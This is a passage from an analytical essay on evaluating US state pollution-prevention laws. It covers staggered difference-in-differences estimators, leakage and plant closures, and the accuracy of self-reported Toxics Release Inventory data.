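Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, worked out what the regression does with any number of adoption dates. Its coefficient is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups of states. Some set adopters against states that never adopt, some set early adopters against states that haven't adopted yet, and the rest set late adopters against states that already have. Larger groups get more weight, and so do groups that adopt near the middle of the study, for purely statistical reasons. For a pair of early and late adopters, the share of the pair's weight that goes to the sound comparison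 is

$$\mu = \frac{1-\bar{D}_E}{1-(\bar{D}_E-\bar{D}_L)}$$

where each D̄ is the fraction of the study that a group spends under the law. In the two-state example these fractions are 2/3 and 1/3, so μ is one half. If the early group adopts soon after the data begin, μ is close to zero and nearly all the weight goes to the forbidden comparison.

Goodman-Bacon tried this on a study of American divorce reform. The standard regression estimated that letting one spouse end a marriage reduced suicides by 3.08 per million women, but the effect had grown over time and averaged closer to 5. More than a third of the variation behind the estimate came from differences in when states adopted the reform. The estimate had the right sign but was too small, which is the usual error when effects build up.

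The forbidden comparisons add no bias if the effect appears immediately and stays constant. Goodman-Bacon (2021), the published version, therefore lists both parallel trends and constant effects over time as conditions for reading the coefficient causally. A planning mandate is unlikely to have a constant effect, since plants first have to write plans and then carry them out.

### Estimators that use only sound comparisons

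Several newer methods never use a state that has already adopted as a control. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, sort places into cohorts by year of adoption and estimate a separate effect for each cohort in each year:

$$ATT(g,t)=E[Y_t(g)-Y_t(\infty)\mid G=g]$$

The effect in year t for places that adopted in year g is the average difference between what happened in those places and what would have happened had they never adopted. The controls are places that never adopt or haven't adopted yet. The researcher then averages the estimates to suit the question, for example across all cohorts three years after adoption.

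In the two-state example, this gives the correct effect of −1 for state E in year 1 and no estimate for year 2, when both states have the law. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) recommends dropping such years because they contain no comparison group. If we add a state that never adopts the law, the method recovers all three true effects.

Abraham and Sun's method, better known as Sun and Abraham's after its published version, uses regression to reach similar estimates. It gives each cohort its own coefficient for each year before or after adoption, then averages the coefficients, weighting them by the cohorts' shares. The controls are places that never adopt or, if there are none, the last cohort to adopt. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method can also use every cohort that has not yet adopted.

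Borusyak and colleagues estimate the α and β terms from uncovered observations alone, use them to predict what each covered plant or state would have done without the law, and subtract the prediction from what it did. This method uses all the earlier years and can be much more precise. In their study of how American households spent tax rebates, confidence intervals from Sun and Abraham's method were 2 to 3.5 times as long as their own. The choice between old and new methods also mattered, since their spending estimates were about half the size of earlier benchmarks.

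These methods still assume parallel trends, and they allow for anticipation only if the researcher specifies how early it could have begun. They help researchers avoid invalid comparisons, but they don't help when no valid comparison is available.

### Event-study plots and tests of earlier trends

An event-study plot shows the estimated difference between adopters and controls for each year before and after adoption. Researchers use it to see how an effect develops and to check for parallel trends. If the points before adoption are close to zero, adopters and controls were moving together. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey, describes each point after adoption as a weighted average of the effects on groups that adopted in different years, all measured the same number of years after adoption.

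Researchers usually make the plot by adding an indicator for each year before and after adoption to the ordinary regression, but this doesn't reliably produce such averages. Abraham and Sun proved that if effects differ between cohorts, the estimate for one year picks up effects from other years. The plot can then show a trend before the law that didn't exist, or hide a real one. When they re-examined how hospital stays affected the finances of 2,813 older Americans, the standard regression suggested that going to hospital reduced people's medical spending and raised their earnings, while their own method gave the opposite results.

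A further problem arises if every state eventually adopts. Imagine two states whose releases both fall by one unit a year throughout the study, though they adopt two years apart. The fall could be a national trend that the laws did not affect. It could also come entirely from the laws, with plants acting further and further ahead of adoption. Borusyak and colleagues show that if τ_h is the estimated effect h years after adoption, then the path

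$$\tau_h+\kappa(h+1)$$

fits the data equally well for any number κ. The plot can be tilted up or down at will. Software often settles the matter by dropping one of the indicators arbitrarily, and the researcher may not notice.

Even a correctly drawn plot is a weak test of parallel trends. Suppose that releases in adopting states were already falling 2 points a year faster than elsewhere. Between the third year before the law and the last year before it, the gap would widen by 4 points. If the standard error of that change is 5 points, a conventional test will detect the drift only about one time in eight. By the fifth year after the law, the same drift will reach 10 points and will look like an effect of the law on the plot.

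Jonathan Roth showed in 2022 that relying on the test can make the error worse. Every point on the plot is measured relative to the last year before the law. If releases in adopting states happen to be unusually high that year, the data pass the test because the high figure hides the earlier decline, and every later fall looks bigger.

Rambachan and Roth (2023) show how to set bounds on the effect from the divergence before the law, which avoids a pass-or-fail verdict. Suppose the estimate for the third year after adoption is a fall of 15 points, and the gap between adopters and controls never moved by more than 2 points in a year before the law. If it could not have drifted faster than that afterwards, drift explains at most 6 points, and the law's effect is a fall of between 9 and 21 points. If it could have drifted twice as fast, the range is 3 to 27, and at two and a half times the earlier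 rate, the range reaches zero. Sampling error would widen all of these ranges. Another version projects the earlier trend forward and calculates how sharply it would have had to bend to explain the result.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) extends sensitivity analysis to Callaway and Sant'Anna's cohort-by-year effects and allows for limited anticipation. *Time-Varying Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Event Studies* (2025) warns that event studies can be severely biased if they omit variables that past events have already determined. Last year's releases would be such a variable if they affect both this year's releases and the chance that a state adopts a law. The paper's estimator suits data that cover many units for only a few years.

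### What this means for the state pollution estimates

Bui and Kapon's main estimate comes from a regression of the standard type, with plant and year effects and an indicator for whether the state had a pollution prevention programme. The numbers of plant-years they report before and after adoption, for 1988 to 2003, imply the following split:

| State adopted a programme | Plants | Years of data before adoption |
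|---|---|---|
| By 1988 | 2,234 | 0 |
| In 1989 | 1,692 | 1 |
| In 1990 | 1,460 | 2 |
| After 1990 | 1,100 | 3 or more |

These groups make up the whole sample, so it contains no plants in states that never adopted. About a third of the plants were covered from the start and can influence the estimate of the programmes' effect only as controls. For a pair of states that adopted in 1989 and 1991, Goodman-Bacon's formula gives the sound comparison one fourteenth of the weight. Across all pairs, ignoring the regression's other control variables, roughly 90 to 97 per cent of the weight goes to forbidden comparisons. The exact share depends on whether the year of adoption counts as before or after.

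This matters only if the effects changed over time, and Bui and Kapon found signs that some did. State grants were associated with a rise of about 12 per cent in reported releases at first, then with a decline of about 3 percentage points a year, so the net effect became a reduction after four years. Effects may also have differed between cohorts. An earlier draft by Bui estimated the reduction at 24 per cent in early-adopting states and 5 per cent in late-adopting ones.

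The bias probably did not create the estimated reduction. If each programme had cut releases by one more point every year, the 1989 and 1991 adopters would have been 15 and 13 points below their counterfactuals by 2003, but the regression would have shown a rise of about a third of a point for the pair. The regression would therefore have understated the benefit if the effects grew over time. It would have overstated the benefit if they faded, because releases in the early-adopting states would have been rising again while those states served as controls. The shortage of data from before adoption is a more serious weakness, which no new estimator can fix.

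A re-estimate with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method would drop the 2,234 plants that were covered from the start. It could provide some evidence on the first two or three years of a programme. After 1992, the only controls would be plants in Nebraska, which number at most 54 in the sample. There would be no controls from 1997, when Nebraska adopted its programme. The re-estimate also could not test earlier trends for the 1989 adopters, so there would be no trend estimates on which to base Rambachan and Roth's bounds for those states.

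Bennear's study of planning mandates is less exposed to the problem of staggered adoption because most states never adopted a mandate. If 14 of 50 equally large states adopted one, half after the second year of a ten-year study and half after the fifth, the standard regression would give forbidden comparisons only 6 or 7 per cent of the weight. By 1991, however, almost every state had some kind of pollution prevention programme, including most of those without a mandate. Her estimate is therefore best read as the effect of mandatory planning and public reporting beyond that of the milder measures spreading at the same time.

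The choice of start date is a bigger concern for her result. The mandates would have looked weaker than they were if plants acted early or the requirements phased in slowly, and stronger if plants postponed cuts. Her finding that mandates increased source reduction has a shorter baseline than her finding on releases, because it relies on a part of the Toxics Release Inventory that, as Petersen explains, originated in the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. A state that adopted its mandate in 1990 therefore has no comparable record of source reduction from before the law.

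Nobody appears to have re-estimated either study with the newer methods and published the results. Petersen's later thesis on state policies compares types of policy and does not revisit the earlier results. It found lower emissions where legislation placed requirements on the state, and no significant association where the requirements fell on facilities. This fits poorly with Bennear's finding, but an undergraduate comparison of broad policy types is not strong evidence against it.

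Bennear's study would be the more useful one to redo, because the release data are public and the statutes of the 14 states should give the enactment dates and the deadlines for plans and progress reports. A researcher could estimate the effect for each year since enactment, repeat the analysis counting from the year each law was proposed, and check whether the largest falls in releases came when plants had to finish their plans. If the timing of the falls matched the plan deadlines across states, they would be hard to attribute to a general change in public mood.

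## Did plants get cleaner, or did the set of plants change?

Bennear's estimate and Bui and Kapon's both concern the releases that plants report, which can fall without any plant becoming cleaner. A state's total falls when plants improve, the aim of a planning mandate, but it also falls when dirty plants close, production moves to another state, or pollution moves somewhere the total doesn't cover, such as from the air into a river.

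Suppose a state has three plants that release 100, 100 and 400 units a year. After the state passes a planning law, the largest plant closes and releases at each of the other two rise to 105. The closed plant's production moves to another state, where it releases 300 units a year.

| What the researcher measures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State total | 600 | 210 | −65% |
| Average per operating plant | 200 | 105 | −47.5% |
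| The two surviving plants | 200 | 210 | +5% |
| State total plus the production that moved | 600 | 510 | −15% |

The state total falls by 65 per cent although releases rose at every surviving plant, and the national total falls by only 15 per cent. Difference-in-differences overstates the reduction even more if the comparison group is the state that received the production. Releases fell by 390 units in the adopting state and rose by 300 in the other, a combined fall of 90. But the estimated effect of the law is a cut of 690 units, which is more than the adopting state released in the first place.

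The surviving plants may still have become more efficient. If each took over some of the closed plant's customers and now makes 10 per cent more, its releases per unit of product fell by about 4.5 per cent.

Researchers can split a change in total releases, ΔE, into the parts that come from survivors, new plants and closures:

$$\Delta E=\sum_{\text{survivors}}(E_{\text{after}}-E_{\text{before}})+\sum_{\text{new plants}}E_{\text{after}}-\sum_{\text{closed plants}}E_{\text{before}}$$

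For the adopting state this is 10 + 0 − 400 = −390. Holladay and LaPLue (2020), in *Decomposing Changes in Establishment Level Emissions with Entry and Exit*, split changes in US manufacturing emissions per unit of output in more detail. For volatile organic compounds, a large class of air pollutants, nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from improvements within plants, and the rest came from production shifting towards cleaner plants. This split doesn't identify what caused the improvements, and it can be very different for a single industry.

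### How chlorine manufacturing got cleaner

Chlorine makers pass an electric current through brine, using one of three kinds of cell. Mercury cells can release mercury, diaphragm cells contain asbestos, and the newer membrane cells are the cleanest. Between 1975 and 2001, membrane plants rose from less than 1 per cent of US capacity to 20 per cent, while mercury plants fell from 22 to 10 per cent. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion* (Snyder, Miller and Stavins, 2003) examines how regulation contributed to this shift, using data on 74 plants from 1976 to 2001. Ten of those plants converted to membrane cells and 37 shut down.

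They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a plant converts in a given year if it hasn't converted already:

$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,e^{X'\beta}$$

Here h₀ is a baseline rate, and X contains the plant's characteristics and the rules that apply to it. A second model of the same form estimates the chance of closure.

None of the rules on chlorine making had a statistically significant effect on conversion. Plants with mercury cells, which faced the strictest rules, were no more likely to convert than plants with diaphragm cells. But this model was based on only eight conversions. Its estimate of the effect of mandatory TRI reporting is compatible with anything from about a quarter of the normal conversion rate to nearly 20 times that rate, so a large effect remains possible.

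Rules on chlorine's users seem to have mattered more. The Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-depleting chemicals made with chlorine, and a 1998 federal rule pushed paper mills towards other bleaches. An otherwise average plant had about a 2 per cent chance of closing in a given year. The Montreal Protocol raised that chance by about 15 percentage points for the plants it affected, and the paper rule raised it by about 11. Snyder and colleagues concluded that regulation spread the cleaner technology by reducing demand for chlorine, which shut down plants with older cells, and not by causing plants to convert.

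The closure result is fragile, as they acknowledge, because their preferred model assumes a constant baseline closure rate. When they let the rate vary, it rose over time, and neither rule's estimated effect remained significant, though both were still large. Both rules arrived well into the period, so it is hard to separate their effects from a general rise in closures, and the data include only about 15 plant-years under the paper rule. The count of closures and conversions doesn't depend on the model, and it is enough to show that an industry can become much cleaner even if few of its plants do.

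### When a closure is a benefit

A plant closure counts as a benefit of a law if the law caused it and the lost production wasn't replaced by equally dirty production elsewhere. The chlorine closures probably meet the second condition, since they followed a loss of customers. If a recession hits the adopting state and closes a plant, releases do fall, but attributing the drop to the law is a mistake.

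A fall in releases is weak evidence for planning if it comes from plants closing, even when the mandate caused the closures. The argument for these laws is that a firm that studies its own risks will find improvements worth making. If a plant shuts because it can't afford the paperwork, releases fall for a different reason, and a tax might have achieved the same thing. Bennear's finding that plants under a mandate took up more source reduction is useful because it concerns operating plants, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in releases came from source reduction.

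### What a balanced panel hides

A balanced panel includes only plants with data for every year of the study, so plants entering or leaving the data can't create a false improvement. Bui and Kapon used one that covers about a third of the available plant-years. In the three-plant example, a balanced panel would correctly show that releases at the surviving plants rose by 5 per cent.

It would also miss the closure, which is a serious omission if the law caused it. New plants drop out of the panel too, including any that open with cleaner equipment. So do plants that stop using toxic chemicals altogether, because they no longer have to report, and these may be a planning law's greatest successes. (Plants that merely slip below the reporting threshold disappear in the same way.)

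A balanced panel can also show an effect where none exists. Suppose that in every state half the plants are cutting their releases by 20 per cent and the other half aren't cutting at all. One state passes a law that drives the second half out of business but changes nothing else. Its surviving plants show an average cut of 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. The law seems to have made plants cut by an extra 10 percentage points, even though no surviving plant did anything differently.

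Bui and Kapon found very different patterns of entry and exit in early-adopting and late-adopting states, which they noted could affect which kinds of plant survive into the panel. They did not estimate how much this changed their results. Bennear's sample is probably not balanced, since it has about 31,000 plants but just under 20,000 reported in an average year from 1988 to 2003. That makes survivorship less of a worry, but closures could affect her estimate, depending on how her regression handles plants that leave.

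One remedy is to keep closed plants in the data and record their later output as zero. *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation* (Curtis, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for jobs and sales under the Clean Air Act. This approach requires a statistical model that accepts zeros, unlike the usual regression on the logarithm of releases. An analyst can then run the study with and without closed plants, and treat closure as a separate outcome.

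### Production that moves within a firm

The Clean Air Act regulates plants more strictly in counties that exceed its pollution limits, so a company with several plants can respond by moving work to a cleaner county. Curtis and colleagues followed plants in heavily polluting industries from 1963 to 1987. By the end, employment at plants in the regulated counties had fallen by 26 per cent relative to plants elsewhere. Among plants owned by companies with more than one, those in regulated counties were 15 percentage points more likely to have closed. Regulation had no such effect on companies with a single plant, which had nowhere to move production. Companies more exposed to the regulation also expanded more at their unregulated plants. In an economic model fitted to these results, growth in unregulated places accounts for about 40 per cent of the relative job decline.

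*Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson 2016) measured the pollution itself, using TRI data on airborne particulates. Regulated plants cut these releases by 38 per cent, but for each regulated plant, releases at the same firm's plants in unregulated counties rose by 13 per cent. The average regulated firm had 1.4 regulated plants, which together cut 4,772 pounds a year, and 21 others that could take on the work. Those 21 each polluted much less, but their releases rose by about 18 per cent (13 per cent for each of the 1.4 regulated plants). This added 2,740 pounds, which offset 57 per cent of the cut. The published version (Gibson 2019) lowered the 13 per cent to 11, which would reduce the offset to roughly half if the other figures stayed the same. These offsets are approximate because they come from applying average percentages to average weights.

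*Intrafirm Leakage* (2020) reports that regulated plants cut emissions under the Act's ozone rules, but that firms fully offset these cuts by shifting production to their other plants and moving plants out of regulated areas.

Before-and-after reviews can miss leakage. In 2006 China set out to make its 1,008 largest industrial energy users more efficient, but officials enforced limits on how much energy each firm used. The government compared the firms' energy use over time, judged the programme effective, and expanded it to about 16,000 firms. *Regulating Conglomerates* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the original firms with others that came under regulation later. The original firms had cut their energy use by 13 to 16 per cent relative to the others, but they did so by producing less, and their efficiency improved no faster. Unregulated firms in the same conglomerates raised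 their output by about 12 per cent, enough to replace 40 per cent of the lost production. The rise occurred only in affiliates in the same narrow line of business, as one would expect if the conglomerates were moving production.

Leakage doesn't always cancel the benefit. Chen and colleagues estimate that the Chinese programme still reduced aggregate energy use by 4 per cent. In the American case, Gibson points out that unregulated counties have cleaner air and about a third as many people on average, so a pound of pollution may do less harm there.

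Planning mandates probably cause less leakage than these rules did. Moving production is expensive, and a law that requires a plan but no particular reduction gives a firm little reason to move. The risk of leakage is greater where regulators make firms carry out costly plans.

### Pollution that moves between air, water and land

Equipment that cleans exhaust gases can leave behind polluted water or solid waste. Gibson describes a power plant that installed scrubbers, which spray water and chemicals through the exhaust, and then dumped the liquid waste into the Allegheny River. Across the TRI, plants under Clean Air Act regulation increased their releases to water by 105 per cent. That percentage applies to a small base, because plants on average release about six times as much to air as to water. A plant that starts with 6 units to air and 1 to water would cut its air releases by 2.3 units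 and add about 1 unit to the water, so a little under half of the air reduction would have moved to water.

Earlier studies of the Act had found no such shift. They treated every plant in a regulated county as regulated, whereas Gibson found that air releases fell only at plants within about a kilometre of a monitor that had recorded a violation. Averaging over the whole county dilutes the effect, and Gibson also got estimates close to zero using the earlier studies' definition. However, Gibson derived the one-kilometre cut-off from the same data, which is a weakness. The estimated rise in water releases stays positive at other distances but is not statistically significant at some of them.

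The TRI makes it possible to total releases to air, water and land, which removes this problem. The total should also include waste that leaves the site, because Holladay and LaPlue found that when plants reduced their own releases to water, they tended to send more to public treatment works.

Switching between chemicals is harder to account for. A plant that replaces 100 pounds of a mild solvent with 20 pounds of a far more toxic one reports an 80 per cent reduction. Researchers can weight each chemical by its toxicity, but different methods can give the same chemical weights that differ by a factor of 1,000, so the choice of method may determine whether the plant appears to have improved.

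### Ideas that reach plants the law doesn't cover

Leakage makes a law look more effective because releases rise in the comparison group. If plants in the comparison group copy what covered plants have learned, the bias goes the other way. Let d be the law's effect on covered plants and s its effect on uncovered ones. Even with perfectly parallel trends, difference-in-differences estimates

$$\hat\tau=d-s$$

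Suppose a law cuts releases at covered plants by 15 units, and production displaced to uncovered plants adds 5 units there. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated fall of 20. If uncovered plants instead copy some of the improvements and cut their own releases by 5, the estimated fall is only 10, even though the law has reduced releases more. If they match the full cut of 15, the estimated effect is zero.

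Bui and Kapon tried to measure this copying. For each plant, they calculated the share of its industry's plants in other states that had access to a state programme offering technical assistance or educational outreach. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the plant's own releases were about 10 per cent lower, or 18 per cent lower in states that were late to adopt a programme. Plants in those states may already have picked up the useful ideas from elsewhere, which could help explain why adoption had no significant effect of its own there.

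These large estimates may instead reflect trends within particular industries. The regressions control for lasting differences between industries and for changes common to all plants in a year, but not for changes specific to one industry over time. If printers everywhere were moving to water-based inks, and many of them were in states with early programmes, the decline would look like an effect of information spreading. The measure also tracks advice and outreach, not planning requirements. A written plan concerns one plant, so it may be less useful to a competitor than a state engineer's general advice, though the plant's owner can easily reuse it at other sites.

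The TRI identifies each plant's parent company, so a researcher could test for both kinds of spillover within firms by repeating Bennear's comparison without any uncovered plant whose parent also has a plant in a state with a mandate. If the estimated reduction shrank, leakage had probably inflated the original estimate, and if it grew, companies had probably made that estimate too low by copying their plans across state lines.

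## How accurate are the toxic releases that plants report?

The results of Bennear and of Bui and Kapon rely on TRI figures that plants estimate themselves, usually without measuring what leaves the site.

An inaccurate register can still support a sound evaluation as long as the inaccuracy doesn't change. If a plant releases Y pounds and reports a fraction q of them, its reported figure is R = qY, and

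$$\Delta\ln R=\Delta\ln Y+\Delta\ln q$$

If every plant always reports half of what it releases, q stays at 0.5, the last term is zero, and the percentage change in reported releases matches the percentage change in actual releases. The comparison between states with and without a planning law is biased when q changes by different amounts in the two groups. Reported releases can then fall faster in states with the law even if actual releases don't.

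### How a plant arrives at its figure

A plant must report a chemical if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and handles enough of the chemical in a calendar year. For most chemicals, that means manufacturing or processing more than 25,000 pounds, or using more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Some chemicals have much lower thresholds, such as 100 pounds for the persistent compounds known as PFAS. The thresholds apply to each chemical separately and are based on the amount a plant handles, not the amount it releases. EPA's *Factors to Consider When Using Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2025) reports that more than 20,000 facilities submit data.

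The TRI doesn't require plants to take new measurements, but a plant that already has representative monitoring data should use them. Other plants make a "reasonable estimate", which a senior manager certifies. *TRI Data Quality Activities* (Senthil 2017), a set of EPA slides, lists the usual methods. A plant can multiply its activity by an emission factor, which is an average release for that kind of process. It can do a material balance, which takes the amount it bought and subtracts what stays in the product or goes elsewhere. Or it can make an engineering calculation.

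A material balance is sensitive to small errors because the release is often a small difference between two large numbers. If a plant buys 100,000 pounds of solvent and calculates that 95,000 pounds end up in its products, it reports a release of 5,000 pounds. A 2 per cent error in the product figure changes the reported release by 38 per cent.

Most emission factors are decades old, according to a 2021 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. EPA's Inspector General concluded in 2006 that they had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries, and some factories may release twice what the factors predict. In 2004, environmental groups projected that national releases of certain carcinogens were four to five times the reported amounts. A factor that is too low by the same proportion every year doesn't distort percentage comparisons, but an unchanged factor can hide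 real progress. If a planning law leads a plant to repair leaking valves, and the plant still multiplies its output by the old factor, its reported releases won't reflect the repairs.

Errors can also make reported releases too high. A Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. ProPublica's reporters found that the apparent increase came from a reporting error. Boeing had begun counting all the chromium in the materials it bought, without subtracting what stayed on the aircraft parts or what its pollution controls captured. EPA staff had earlier asked the plant about its data, and the plant had told them the data were accurate.

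The reporters then tried to contact the 200 plants whose reported emissions implied the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 companies that replied, 29 per cent found errors. This rate can't be generalised to the whole register, because a list of the highest figures will include unusually many overstatements, which companies are more willing to correct than understatements. A plant that reported far too little would probably not have been on the list.

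EPA's software checks for sudden jumps and for identical figures in successive years, and its staff contact hundreds of plants with questions. But EPA can rarely prove an estimate wrong without measurements, and its penalties are almost always for failing to report rather than for reporting the wrong amount. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis* (2020) found the data 99 per cent complete, which suggests that few reports are missing but doesn't show that the reported amounts are correct. Companies can also revise old reports, so researchers who download the same year's data at different times may get different results. Several plants edited their figures for ethylene oxide after EPA concluded that it was 30 times as carcinogenic as previously thought.

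### Air monitors and first digits

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with concentrations at EPA's pollution monitors. Large reported drops did not always come with similar drops at the monitors. Some plants may have exaggerated their progress, but monitors also pick up emissions from traffic and from plants too small to report. If reporting plants account for 40 per cent of a chemical at a monitor and halve their emissions while other emissions stay the same, the concentration falls by only 20 per cent.

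De Marchi and Hamilton also used Benford's law, a regularity in the first digits of many large collections of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, 30.1 per cent of figures start with 1, 17.6 per cent with 2 and 4.6 per cent with 9. The pattern tends to appear when numbers range from very small to very large. A release has to double to go from 1,000 to 2,000 pounds but grow by only 11 per cent to go from 9,000 to 10,000, so more figures fall in the first range. People who invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern, so investigators use it to look for fraud.

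De Marchi and Hamilton expected a chemical's reported emissions to have more numbers starting with low digits than high ones if its monitored concentrations did. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't fit this pattern, so de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

Lead reports seem to have become more accurate after a 2001 EPA rule on lead. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford tests to reports from before and after the rule and found a significant rise in accuracy. This puzzled them, because the rule required more abatement while the chance of an audit and the expected penalties for misreporting had apparently fallen. They suggest that plants had invested in better systems to comply with the rule, and that the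 public had become more aware of lead's dangers. If they are right, a rule can change q and releases at the same time, and a planning mandate could easily do the same because it makes plants study their own chemical use.

The more recent *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues, 2024) found a close match with Benford's law in total releases at 7,684 sites in areas with a history of flooding. The share of sites with each first digit differed from the law by an average of 0.35 percentage points. The researchers took this as a sign that errors and manipulation are not widespread, but acknowledged that it doesn't confirm any individual value. This is compatible with the earlier result on lead and nitric acid, because a problem with two chemicals might not show up in totals that cover hundreds.

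The test is also fairly insensitive. If a tenth of the sites had made up their totals, with every first digit equally likely, the average difference would have been about 0.6 percentage points, which is roughly the usual limit for "close conformity".

Benford tests can't detect a consistent understatement. Multiplying every number in a large collection by the same number doesn't change the pattern of first digits, so the data would fit equally well if every plant reported half its releases. An outdated emission factor can pass the test for the same reason. The test also can't detect releases that plants leave out. A bad fit doesn't prove dishonesty, since honest plants may round their estimates or use similar amounts of a chemical. The test is useful for finding numbers that people invented or copied, if there are enough of them.

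### Chemicals that drop below the threshold

A plant can also report less without making an error. If it reduces its use of a solvent from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, it no longer has to report the solvent, and anyone who adds up the plant's releases will count the missing figure as zero.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated how much the reporting threshold matters in Massachusetts, where plants must report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. The state's form also has an optional question about why a plant stopped reporting a chemical. Between 1990 and 1999, plants stopped reporting a chemical 3,758 times. They answered the question in about a third of these cases, and two-thirds of the answers were that the plant still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold. Plants whose use had been close to the threshold were more likely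 to give this reason. Bennear used that relationship to predict the reason for plants that didn't answer.

She then had to estimate what the plants were still releasing. Stavins and Miller give an example of a plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in 1992, a total of 1,000. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of one chemical, and the other drops below the threshold.

| Assumption about the unreported chemical | Total for 1993 (pounds) | Fall since 1992 |
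|---|---|---|
| Releases stopped | 495 | 50.5% |
| Releases stayed at 500 pounds | 995 | 0.5% |
| Releases fell by 5%, the average yearly decline | 970 | 3% |

Most users of the TRI make the assumption in the top row without realising it. For Massachusetts as a whole, it implies that total releases fell by 54 per cent between 1991 and 1999. If releases of each dropped chemical stayed permanently at their last reported level, the fall was only 31 per cent. Bennear's main finding, that the thresholds may account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline, comes from this gap of 23 percentage points.

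The 40 per cent is an upper limit, because a plant that uses less of a chemical will probably release less of it too. If releases of the chemicals that plants stopped reporting followed the average trend, total releases fell by 36 per cent, and the thresholds account for about a third of the reported decline. Under the same assumption, the thresholds account for only a tenth of the decline in releases at the plants' own sites between 1990 and 1999. Some evidence supports the more pessimistic view. In 287 cases a plant later went back above the threshold, and its releases were then about 800 pounds higher on average than in its last report. But these plants' use of the chemical had recovered, so they may not be typical.

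Bennear also found that sorting plants into quarters, from cleanest to dirtiest, may put them in the wrong quarter up to 45 per cent of the time. A regulator who used the register to choose the dirtiest quarter for inspection could miss many of the plants that belong in it. The same errors would affect studies that match plants on past releases.

### Could the threshold explain the benefit of planning laws?

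The federal thresholds are the same in every state, so they bias a comparison only if plants under a mandate drop below them more often. This is quite likely, because a planning law encourages plants to use less of a chemical, which takes some of them below the threshold. Where the duty to plan also has a threshold, as in Massachusetts, a plant just above it can avoid the duty by using slightly less.

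Suppose that a planning law has no effect on actual releases, and that by the end of a study the register misses a share u₁ of releases in states with the law and u₀ elsewhere. If it missed nothing at the start, reported releases under the law will appear to have changed, relative to other states, by

$$\frac{1-u_1}{1-u_0}-1$$

If plants fail to report 30 per cent of their releases under the law and 20 per cent elsewhere, the law appears to cut releases by 12.5 per cent even when true releases are the same. That is as large as the effect Bui and Kapon found for state programmes. They used plants that reported every year, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a plant can stop reporting one chemical and go on reporting others.

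Bennear's 2007 estimate that plants under planning mandates cut releases by "30% more" is harder to explain by under-reporting, unless the effect was smaller than it sounds. If the phrase means that releases were 30 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been, the register would have to miss 37 per cent of releases in mandate states, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere. Her own worst case for Massachusetts reached 36 per cent only in 1999, and all 14 mandate states would have had to average about that much. On the smallest reading, mandated plants cut releases by 26 per cent and others by 20, which leaves reported releases only 7.5 per cent lower. The register would then have to miss only 17 per cent in mandate states, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere, which is plausible.

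Plants that dropped below thresholds more often would tend to report fewer chemicals. Bennear tested for this, but Stavins and Miller's summary of the effects she found mentions only larger cuts and more source reduction. This is mild evidence against the threshold explanation. A better test would repeat her comparison with every dropped chemical held at its last reported level. The federal register doesn't record why a plant stopped reporting, so this test would be biased against the laws, because it would count chemicals that plants had eliminated as still being released. But if it still showed a clear benefit, the thresholds could hardly be the cause.

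### What source-reduction projects add

Since 1991, plants have had to report their projects to create less waste. *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* (Ranson, Cox and colleagues, 2015) used 334,000 of these projects to estimate the effect of a typical one. Releases of the targeted chemical fell by 16 per cent relative to other chemicals at the same plant, and by 9 per cent relative to the same chemical at other plants in the industry. Trends in releases had been similar before the projects began, and the reductions lasted at least five years. Changing raw materials cut releases by about 20 per cent, while better inventory control had no detectable effect.

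Ranson and colleagues left out a chemical in any year when the plant didn't report it, instead of counting it as zero. Chemicals that fell below the reporting threshold therefore can't have created the 16 per cent reduction. If anything, the estimate is too low, because the most successful projects may have taken a chemical out of the data. Substitution could make the estimate too high. If a plant replaces one listed chemical with another, releases of the first fall and releases of the second rise, so comparing the two exaggerates the benefit.

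These results make it more believable that planning laws reduced releases, since Bennear found that mandated plants were more likely to carry out such projects. They also allow a rough check on the size of her estimate. The plants in Ranson and colleagues' data carried out about one project for every four years in which they reported a chemical, or two to three in a decade. If the effects of successive projects multiply, cutting releases by 30 per cent would take two to four extra projects per chemical, so mandated plants would have had to do roughly twice as many as usual, or more. Cutting releases by 7.5 per cent would take less than one extra project. Plants could have reduced releases in other ways, but the smaller reading of Bennear's result fits the project data more easily.

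EPA's *Measuring the Impact of Source Reduction* extends the analysis to 470,000 projects and estimates that they prevented between 6 and 19 billion pounds of releases from 1991 to 2021. The range is wide because the estimate varies with the comparison group used. The total covers every project, whatever prompted it, so it is not an estimate of what planning laws achieved. It also relies on the releases that plants reported. A plant that estimates its releases from the amount of solvent it buys will show a reduction when it buys less, even if its equipment has started to leak more.

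### Measuring at the fence

A monitor at the boundary of a plant can detect leaks that an emission factor misses. It measures concentrations, not pounds released, so researchers have to allow for wind and emissions from neighbouring plants. But the result doesn't depend on the plant's own estimate of its releases.

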